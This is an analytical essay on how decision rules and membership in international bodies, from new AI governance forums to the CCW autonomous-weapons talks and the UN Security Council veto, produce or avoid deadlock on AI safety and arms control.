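# How voting rules and membership cause or prevent deadlock in international AI safety bodies

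## What a decision rule is, and which bodies now deal with AI safety

A decision rule sets how much agreement an international body needs among its members before it can act. Some bodies require every member to agree, and others require only a majority. The UN Security Council requires nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of its five permanent members. Since 2023, governments have created several new bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them cover safety questions, such as how to test powerful models or what developers should have to do before releasing one. Whether these bodies can act on such questions depends partly on their decision rules and on whether their members include strategic rivals such as the United States, China and Russia.

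### One proposal, five states

Suppose a joint body of five states, A to E, is considering a safety limit that would bar developers from releasing any model above a certain size until an outside laboratory has tested it. A, B and C want the limit. D dislikes it but will not object, and abstains if there is a vote. E, which has the fastest-growing AI industry of the five, opposes it. If the body adopts nothing, each state goes on setting its own rules or none. In the table below, the states' positions stay the same and only the decision rule changes.

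| Rule | What happens to the limit | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members (3 of 5) | Passes | Any three |
| Two thirds of all members (4 of 5) | Fails, with three in favour | Any two |
| Two thirds of those voting for or against | Passes, 3 to 1 | Any two |
| Consensus (no member formally objects) | Fails on E's objection | Any one |
| Unanimity (every member votes in favour) | Fails; D's abstention would be enough | Any one |
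| Majority, with a veto reserved for E | Fails | E |
| Weighted votes (A, B and C one each, D two, E five), majority of the ten | Fails, with three votes in favour | E |

The right-hand column shows the blocking minority, the smallest group of members that can stop a decision. If each of *n* members has one vote and a decision needs *k* votes, *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it. Raising the threshold from three votes to four therefore cuts the blocking minority from three states to two. At five votes it falls to one, so every member has a veto, the power to stop a decision alone. A treaty can also give a veto to a named state, and weighted votes can create a veto that the treaty doesn't mention, as when the other four states cannot reach six votes without E's five.

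Small differences in how a rule is worded can also change the result. The limit fails if it needs two-thirds of all members but passes if it needs two-thirds of those voting, because D's abstention is then not counted.

Deadlock is a body's repeated failure to decide a matter on its agenda even though many members want a decision, so a single failed vote does not count. If A, B and C propose the limit again every year and E blocks it every year, the body is deadlocked. E loses nothing from this because its developers keep releasing models, and each year of talks leaves the other members with more to undo.

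Suppose instead that the body uses majority voting and adopts the limit over E's opposition. E may still refuse to apply it, and might never have joined if it had expected this outcome. A rule that makes it easier for a body to reach decisions can therefore still work badly, because the states that matter may not comply with those decisions or may not join under that rule.

### What the designers of a body can vary

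Real organisations mix these arrangements. The law professors Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, surveyed the main voting systems and judged all of them unsatisfactory in one way or another. Their list of the choices open to a designer, which Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reproduces, has five entries:

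- Votes can be equal, one per state, or weighted.
- The threshold can sit anywhere from a bare majority to consensus.
- States with similar interests can form separate chambers, each of which must approve. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which deals with deep-sea mining, works this way on substantive matters.
- The body's authority can be wide or narrow. It may bind its members or only advise them, on grave matters or minor ones.
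- Different decisions can follow different rules. Ministers in the Council of the European Union need unanimity on tax and security but only a qualified majority, a set share above one half, on much else.

These choices affect one another. According to Forethought's history of the subject, the technical unions of the nineteenth century were among the first to adopt majority voting, partly because their powers were so limited that states could accept being outvoted. The strictest rules in its survey usually apply to decisions about money, security or changes to the founding treaty. Forethought calls the survey a rough note, drawn partly from conversations with language models, so it is more reliable for the broad pattern than for any single entry.

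*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, describes the trade-off in choosing a voting threshold. If *k* members must agree, the cost of reaching a decision, *D*(*k*), rises with *k* because more members have to be persuaded and each can hold out for a better deal. The harm a member can expect from decisions taken against its will, *X*(*k*), falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at unanimity. The best rule on this account is the *k* that minimizes *D*(*k*) + *X*(*k*), which would be unanimity if *D*(*k*) were always zero.

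Posner and Sykes apply the same reasoning to states and call the second cost "exploitation costs". The model has some laboratory support. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) found that groups tended towards less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and being outvoted did little harm, and that such rules raised the groups' profits.

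Findings from laboratory groups are hard to apply to treaties, because a government can decline to join. Forethought reads the literature as showing that states readily accept unanimity but then struggle to act under it, while majority voting makes action easier but deters powerful states. Posner and Sykes also expect groups of similar states to adopt lower voting thresholds than mixed groups, which suggests that rivals will insist on high ones.

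Posner and Sykes attribute problems with voting in international bodies more to the difficulty of designing a good voting system than to the great powers. They propose quadratic voting, in which a member pays for extra votes and the total price rises with the square of the number it casts, though they concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon. Their diagnosis fits a group of like-minded states better than a group of rivals, because a government that wants no limits on AI will object under any voting system.

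### The AI bodies as of December 2026

| Body | Members | Decision rule | Power to bind | US and China both in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | None published | None | US only |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, as individuals | None in its founding text | None | Nationals of both |
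| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | None in its founding text; co-chairs write a summary | None | Yes |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | None; each signs or declines | None | Yes |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 46 countries and the EU | Consensus to admit members | None | US only |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify | None in operation | Yes, on parties, once in force | US signed; China did not |
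| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | Consensus, then two thirds of those voting | Unsettled | China only |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Parties to a 1980 weapons treaty | Consensus | Only through a new protocol, on states that ratify it | Yes |

The first body on the list is the network of government institutes that test advanced models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations. In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's present name, which drops the word "Safety", and Britain's role as coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports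 the network's first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping results comparable. A voting rule would add little, since institutes can ignore any recommended method they dislike.

One resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created both UN bodies and limits them to non-military AI. The Panel has forty members, with no more than two from any one country. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution requires them to elect co-chairs but doesn't specify how they should settle disagreements over the text. They may not always have to, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the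 Panel's task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write the summary themselves. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A decision rule could start to matter at the second session, in New York in May 2027, because the resolution requires that session's co-chairs to hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. It doesn't specify how much agreement is needed.

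The Assembly itself does vote, and it appointed the Panel's members that way. The founding resolution passed by consensus in August 2025, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. But when the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of forty names on 12 February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members recorded no vote.

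The American objection alone would have stopped the appointments under consensus, but it did not delay them under the Assembly's voting rule. The United States also had little to lose, because the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Martha Palmer, an American, and Jian Wang of China both sit on the Panel as individuals. The vote shows that a majority can appoint the members of an advisory body over a leading AI power's objection, but it is not evidence that a majority could impose a limit on such a power.

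At the same meeting, Britain's delegate urged the forty experts to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. In July, after the first report, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* still proposed procedures and disclosures for the Panel to adopt.

The AI summits (Britain in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025, New Delhi in 2026) have no standing membership. The host chooses whom to invite, so Britain could invite China in 2023 despite objections at home. Each government then decides whether to sign the declaration, which is not binding. No government can block it. When the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, the declaration went ahead with the other signatures.

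The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, now runs GPAI. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, membership is limited to applicants that adhere to the OECD's AI principles and win the consensus of existing members. Any one member can therefore keep a newcomer out. Member countries take part on an equal footing in a Plenary that approves the work programme and endorses policy papers.

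The remaining three bodies are based on treaties. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, found in the summer of 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

WAICO is China's project. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce binding rules without a further treaty, but the functions he lists from the agreement, such as aligning standards and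 building policy consensus, do not show whether it could.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the convention. The experts' mandate for the talks ran until a review conference in November 2026.

### Why the presence of rivals matters

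A few states have ties to bodies on both sides of the divide. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network and signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil and Serbia, both members of GPAI, signed it too. The United States and China, the two leading AI developers, meet only at the UN and at the summits. Even there, contact can be limited. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States took part in the Geneva Dialogue at working level.

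A sound method for testing models is useful to the network's ten members whether or not China adopts it. But a state that accepts a limit on what developers may build gives something up, and it wants to know that its competitors have accepted the limit too.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes that advanced chips and AI capability remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues cite UN Panel figures showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A limit that the United States did not join would therefore miss most of the activity it was meant to govern.

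Leaving out China looks safer on those numbers, but perhaps not for long. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only cyber capability and excludes unreleased models. Still, it suggests that if American and allied developers stopped at some level of cyber capability, Chinese developers could reach it within months.

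If a body includes both powers and works by consensus, either of them can block the limit. If it works by majority, the power that expects to lose has reason to stay out or ignore the result. No AI body that includes both has yet decided whether to adopt a binding limit on advanced models, so the evidence on how rivals behave under each rule comes mostly from older organisations that have dealt with weapons, nuclear material, trade and money.

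## Consensus: one objection stops a decision

Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity, because members do not have to vote in favour. Under the World Trade Organization's founding agreement, a decision has consensus if no member present formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can therefore let it pass by staying silent, staying away, or recording its reservations without formally objecting.

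Some bodies let a member abstain without blocking a decision. The EU treaties require unanimity on tax, but an abstention does not prevent unanimity. Under the OECD's convention, a decision applies to the other members but not to a member that abstains.

In a meeting, the chair asks whether anyone objects to a text and, if no one does, brings down a gavel. The chair has usually found out in private beforehand who would object. Members can also decide in writing through a "silence procedure", in which the chair circulates a text and it passes unless a member objects before a deadline. The UN General Assembly worked this way for part of 2020, during the pandemic, with a deadline of at least 72 hours. During those months, any one of its 193 members could block a decision, which they cannot do under the Assembly's ordinary voting rules.

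The chair also has some say over what counts as an objection, though overruling a lone objector is safer when the objector is weak. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared the agreement adopted while Bolivia was still objecting, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Bolivia could do little about it. Two years later, in Doha, the Qatari president of the conference declared a package adopted over Russian protests. The following June, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus refused to accept the agenda of one of the negotiating bodies, which then did no substantive work during its two-week session.

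### Autonomous weapons: the talks up to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then created a standing group of governmental experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group also works by consensus. In 2021 it reportedly made real progress towards the outline of a ban, but Russia and other opponents stopped it from submitting a report (Arms Control Association, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

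The group's mandate has changed slowly. In 2021, its task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, its task became to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025).

The group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state can accept a paragraph one year and withdraw its acceptance the next, so it can veto any part of the text or the whole. The group did adopt a final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but also counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

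Meanwhile, Russia was using the consensus rule to block procedural decisions. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, Russia complained of barriers to its participation at a 2022 session of the expert group and blocked basic procedural decisions for two days, until the Brazilian chair moved the meeting to an informal format. The webcast then ended. Switzerland answered that it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. Britain pointed out that pandemic rules had kept its own delegates from the 2021 review conference and that it had not held up that meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*.

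In 2024 the dispute was about observers. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if non-governmental bodies spoke once each, informally, after the states had finished, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* quotes it. That year's annual meeting was also informal. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* notes that its Ugandan president had taken the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and that delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

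### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

At the Seventh Review Conference, the parties could replace these mandates with an order to negotiate a treaty. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push. An Ireland-led group wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of the year, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

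The dispute began the week before, when two annual meetings under existing CCW protocols, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that under Russia's terms, observers would speak in a single slot at the end of the day, and the whole slot would stop if any party complained that a statement was political. The main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the terms "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected, so it and Russia, the two main opponents of a treaty, were not working together on procedure.

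On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda. Delegates kept talking informally despite the block, but the conference had no formally adopted agenda or rules of procedure all week. The same day, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to American radio reports cited in Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, proposed a two-year mandate for a binding protocol.

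The size of the majority for that protocol depends on which states are counted as supporters. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. Midway through the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a figure Jurist repeats. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's estimate of about a dozen outright opponents. These figures all come from a campaign group, and a government that is "open to" negotiating has committed itself to very little. Still, the 66 parties counted in August are a majority of the CCW's 128.

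*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, and part of the account relies on what delegates said about closed meetings, but it is specific about the sequence of drafts. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which drafters use to mark words that someone has not accepted. The text then changed as follows.

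| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
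| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was. The word "negotiate" caused more difficulty because the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes Russia repeatedly raising objections and proposing small amendments on the Friday, and Russian and American delegates huddling around the chair as the 6 p.m. deadline approached.

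The majority made nearly all the concessions. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that day, and several of the treaty's strongest supporters softened their positions in the final hours for this reason. Russian and American delegates did not have this worry, because without an agreement both countries would remain free to develop the weapons as before. Although either side can block a decision under consensus, the rule favours the side that can accept having no agreement.

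Under the deal, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only at the end whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They will decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding protocol.

Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The older mandates slightly support the Swiss view. The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", but what the group must produce has since changed from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument". That change took five years, and none of the three versions commits anyone to a binding rule.

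### What the objectors said

On substance, the United States and Russia argue that the law of war already covers these weapons, because it requires any attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever machine selects the target. On this view a new treaty would add little, and the United States prefers voluntary norms that each state applies through its own controls. In a 2018 working paper, the United States also argued that more autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Russia holds that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and in a 2024 paper it tied that balance to the consensus framework. The majority replies that governments wrote the existing law for human decisions and that it leaves too much unsettled when software picks the target.

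In a separate defence of its block on the agenda, Russia accused the EU of continuing to "abuse its status as an observer" by making the discussion political. Some outside Russia sympathize with that complaint. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that many delegations see the EU as a "disruptive actor" that is outspoken on Ukraine and comparatively quiet about Gaza.

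Besides Russia and the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc. Under consensus, a government that opposes a proposal can stay silent if another government objects, because one objection is enough to block it. It is therefore hard to tell from the record how many parties would have voted against a protocol if they had been made to vote.

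### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, a second disarmament body in Geneva, has done worse. It has 65 members, including all nine states with nuclear weapons, and its rules require consensus to conduct its work and adopt decisions. Each year its members must agree on a new agenda and programme of work, and any negotiating committee lapses when the year ends. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore block negotiations by objecting to the programme of work, without arguing against the treaty.

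The last treaty text the Conference agreed was the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 1992. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty, and the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly. Since then the main candidate for a new treaty has been a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Members had already agreed in 1995 on the terms for negotiating this ban. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and lapsed. China then wanted parallel talks on weapons in outer space, the United States refused, and the negotiations stalled for years.

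In May 2009 the Conference finally adopted a programme of work that included the fissile-material negotiations. Pakistan did not block the programme, but it then objected to the arrangements for carrying it out, so no talks took place that year. Pakistan has blocked the negotiations ever since.

Pakistan has openly explained its objection. India, its rival, has the larger potential to make bombs, and a treaty that stops only future production would lock in any gap between their stocks. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that control nuclear exports, exempted India from its main restriction on trade. Pakistan argued that India could now buy foreign fuel for its civilian reactors and save its own uranium for weapons. It wanted a treaty that covered existing stocks too. Pakistan sees this as a matter of national survival. A majority vote would not have resolved the objection, because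 Pakistan could have declined to sign, and India would then have had little reason to stop producing.

Pakistan is on the other side in the CCW. It has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, and it told the November conference that the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Governments seem to judge the consensus rule by whether they need a veto at the time, so it is hard to classify them as supporters or opponents of it.

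Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". She writes that this kind of system is open to "strategic exploitation", because any member can gain outsized leverage by withholding its agreement. The observer dispute fits that description well, since Russia held up a whole conference over who could speak and when, but Pakistan's refusal fits it less well, because Pakistan is blocking the treaty it objects to.

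### The case for consensus

Consensus keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and none of them has joined the landmine or cluster-munition treaties, which other states negotiated outside it. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a member's expected harm from being outvoted is zero, so a government can send experts, listen and help with drafting without any risk that the others will bind it against its will.

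Consensus is also easier to reach in practice than the word "veto" suggests, because a state that objects alone has to do so openly and explain itself to its allies. Many governments that would not vote for a text will still let it pass.

Consensus has also produced binding treaties. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them in large numbers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a larger example, banning a whole class of weapons and opening military and industrial sites to international inspectors, some at short notice. The United States, Russia and China all joined. The United States and Russia held the largest stocks of chemical weapons, and both have since destroyed all the stocks they declared.

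Sceptics reply that in these cases the powers already wanted the same thing. The history of the chemical talks mostly bears them out. A working group began in 1980, and for years it got nowhere near a treaty under the same consensus rule that later delivered one. What changed was the position of the two big arsenals:

- In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections at short notice.
- In June 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had.
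- In 1991, after a war in which American troops had feared Iraqi gas, President Bush gave up the demand to keep a small reserve until every capable state had joined, and renounced retaliation in kind.

The blinding-laser ban looks similar, because the Pentagon had renounced such weapons a few weeks before the parties adopted the ban. Since tightening the rules on mines in 1996, the CCW's members have not restricted another type of weapon, although they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

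The chemical talks ended in agreement even though the countries' interests were not fully aligned. In 1992 the German chair, Adolf von Wagner, stopped compiling disputed wording in brackets and put forward a compromise text as a package. Several developing countries disliked the export controls it left in place, and China had doubts about the inspections, but none of them blocked it. Under consensus they only had to refrain from objecting, whereas a unanimity rule would have required them to vote for the text. By then, staying silent was much easier than wrecking a treaty both superpowers wanted. Von Wagner's method would hardly have worked in Geneva in 2026, when the objectors included the United States and Russia.

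In July 2025 a UN working group on cyber security, open to all member states, adopted its final report by consensus and set up a permanent forum for further discussion. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that the group's Singaporean chair asked delegates to leave a "finely balanced package" alone. The method resembles von Wagner's, but agreeing to keep meeting is a much smaller concession than giving up a weapon.

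For AI, this suggests that a consensus body containing both the United States and China could agree on definitions, test methods or another round of talks while the two still disagree about limits. It could adopt a limit once both wanted one. That took twelve years for chemical weapons, an old technology that the main owners had come to see as a burden, and few people in either government would describe advanced AI that way.

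### Variants of the rule

Designers who want to keep the great powers in but have fewer decisions blocked can make three main adjustments. The table applies them to Geneva in November 2026, with every state's position held fixed.

| Rule | Russia's block on the agenda | Mandate for a binding protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus on everything (the actual practice) | Holds | Fails |
| Consensus on substance, majority vote on procedure | Probably ends | Fails |
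| Consensus minus one | Ends, unless an ally joins Russia | Fails, because Russia and the United States both object |
| Consensus, then a vote at two thirds of all parties | Probably ends | Needs 86 votes |

**Requiring consensus only on substance**, and deciding procedure by majority, would have given the conference a formal agenda and probably let the EU speak. It would not have produced a treaty mandate, since the last night's argument was about substance. It would help the Conference on Disarmament more, because members could adopt annual timetables by majority and a committee could at least start work, though Pakistan could still refuse the finished text. The main weakness is that states can disagree about which decisions are procedural. Supporters of a treaty tend to see a decision to open negotiations on it as procedural, while a state that fears the treaty sees it as substantive.

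**Consensus minus one** removes an accused state's veto over its own case, but any other member can still block the decision. The body that is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted the rule in January 1992 for members guilty of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of their commitments. It covers only political steps that apply outside the offender's territory. Members used it in July 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia. It was of little use after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Belarus could object on Russia's behalf. If a body extended the formula to every decision, blocking one would take two states instead of one, and a great power can normally find a second.

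**A fallback vote** changes more, because every member knows during the talks that the majority can eventually proceed without its agreement. In Geneva, a two-thirds majority would have required 86 of the 128 parties. The August count of 66 falls short, but the later count of 98 would be enough if all of those states are parties and those merely "open to" negotiating would have voted yes. A vote might also have revealed the quieter opponents. The General Assembly does vote, though its approval binds no state. It had backed negotiations shortly before by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, according to press reports collected in Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*.

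From 1973, the UN conference that wrote the Law of the Sea treaty worked under an agreement not to vote on substance until its members had exhausted every effort at consensus. They bargained for more than eight years under this rule. In April 1982 the United States, under a new president, demanded changes to the rules on deep-sea mining and then insisted on a vote. It lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions, and has still not joined the treaty.

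## Vetoes reserved for named powers

The founders of the United Nations wanted a Security Council that could overrule weaker members without driving away the strongest ones, so they gave a veto to its five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia has held since 1991), Britain and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

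The UN Charter, as quoted in the UN's *Vote and Majority Required*, gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote. A decision on substance needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A decision on procedure needs any nine votes, and nobody can veto it. The Charter's literal wording requires all five permanent members to vote yes on substance, but in practice an abstention does not block a decision. In January 2020 a resolution passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council*.

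Unlike a member of a consensus body, an elected member of the Council can block a decision only if at least six others also withhold their votes. Abstaining is enough, because a decision needs nine yes votes, however many members vote. On 30 October 2026 Russia proposed extending the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara for a year. Three members voted for the draft, one voted against and eleven abstained, so it failed without a veto (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

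Russia stopped the autonomous-weapons conference from adopting an agenda in November 2026, but it cannot do that in the Council, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. When Russia challenged the Council's agenda in March 2024, the other members outvoted it and went on with the meeting. China lost a similar vote in December 2017, when it tried to stop a discussion of human rights in North Korea. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018), that was the fourth year in a row that the Council had voted to hold that discussion.

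Members can still dispute which matters are procedural. In 1945 four of the five powers declared that a permanent member could veto the decision on this question. That would let a permanent member veto twice, first to have a matter classed as substantive and then to defeat it. The General Assembly responded in 1949 by recommending a list of decisions for the Council to treat as procedural. A new body could avoid the problem by putting such a list in its founding treaty.

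### Who has used the veto, and when

The table follows *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which covers the period up to 7 April 2026. It leaves out two vetoes cast in private meetings, for which the official record names no state.

| State | 1946–1989 | 1990 to April 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | 30 |
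| China | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 232 | 88 | 320 |

These 320 vetoes stopped 265 proposals, because two or three states sometimes vetoed the same proposal. About a third of the Soviet and Russian vetoes blocked applications for UN membership. At least three more vetoes followed later in 2026, two on Iran and one on Western Sahara.

States have used the veto most when they expected to be outvoted. Until the mid-1960s most UN members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union was repeatedly outnumbered. The United States cast no vetoes until March 1970. Decolonisation changed the membership, and from 1966 to 1989 the United States vetoed far more drafts than the Soviet Union, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). Many American vetoes have protected Israel. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's official *Security Council* veto list records six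 on the Palestinian question between October 2023 and September 2025.

The rate of vetoes has also changed with relations among the powers. The five permanent members cast 36 vetoes in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the next ten years. China cast all fifteen of its vetoes from 2007 to 2025 together with Russia.

The number of vetoes cast understates the effect of the veto, because sponsors often drop a draft once a permanent member has threatened to block it. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) explains that nobody can measure this effect well because a draft is recorded only if its sponsor circulates it as a Council document, and sponsors mostly do that when they expect it to pass. Sponsors also weaken drafts to avoid a veto. In April 2026 the sponsors of a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz repeatedly watered it down in the hope that Russia and China would abstain,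 as AP's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (2026) reports. Both vetoed it anyway, but if they had abstained, the weakened text would have passed and no veto would have been counted.

There is a smaller error in the other direction, because sponsors sometimes force a vote on a draft they know will fail, to put the objector on record. A veto in that case does not change the outcome.

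### The end of the North Korea panel

Vetoes usually block new measures, but on 28 March 2024 Russia used one to end an existing body, the panel of experts that investigated breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. The Security Council had created the panel in 2009 and renewed its mandate unanimously every year for fourteen years. This time thirteen members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia voted against, so the mandate expired at the end of April.

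According to the UN record of the meeting, Russia complained that the sanctions were losing their relevance and that the panel published biased findings drawn from headlines and poor photographs. It also objected that the sanctions had no end date, and it had asked for a clause ending them all after a year. The American delegate said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate said that Russia was getting munitions and missiles from North Korea for its war in Ukraine, and compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

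According to Malta's delegate, the sponsors had agreed to make the panel's midterm report confidential and to link the renewal to a wider discussion of the sanctions. But if Russia wanted the reporting to stop, neither concession would achieve that, while the mandate would lapse by itself if it wasn't renewed.

The sanctions survived because they had no expiry date. To lift them, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France. Any member with a veto can block the lifting of an open-ended measure or the renewal of a temporary one. Under the one-year clause Russia proposed, the sanctions would have needed renewal the following spring, and Russia could have ended them alone by vetoing it.

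CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes the vote as arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine sanctions that Russia had itself supported. Russia agreed to create the panel when it had little to hide from it, but by 2024 its interests had changed. Any monitoring body whose mandate needs renewing faces this problem. In 2017, Russia had ended a UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria by vetoing its renewal.

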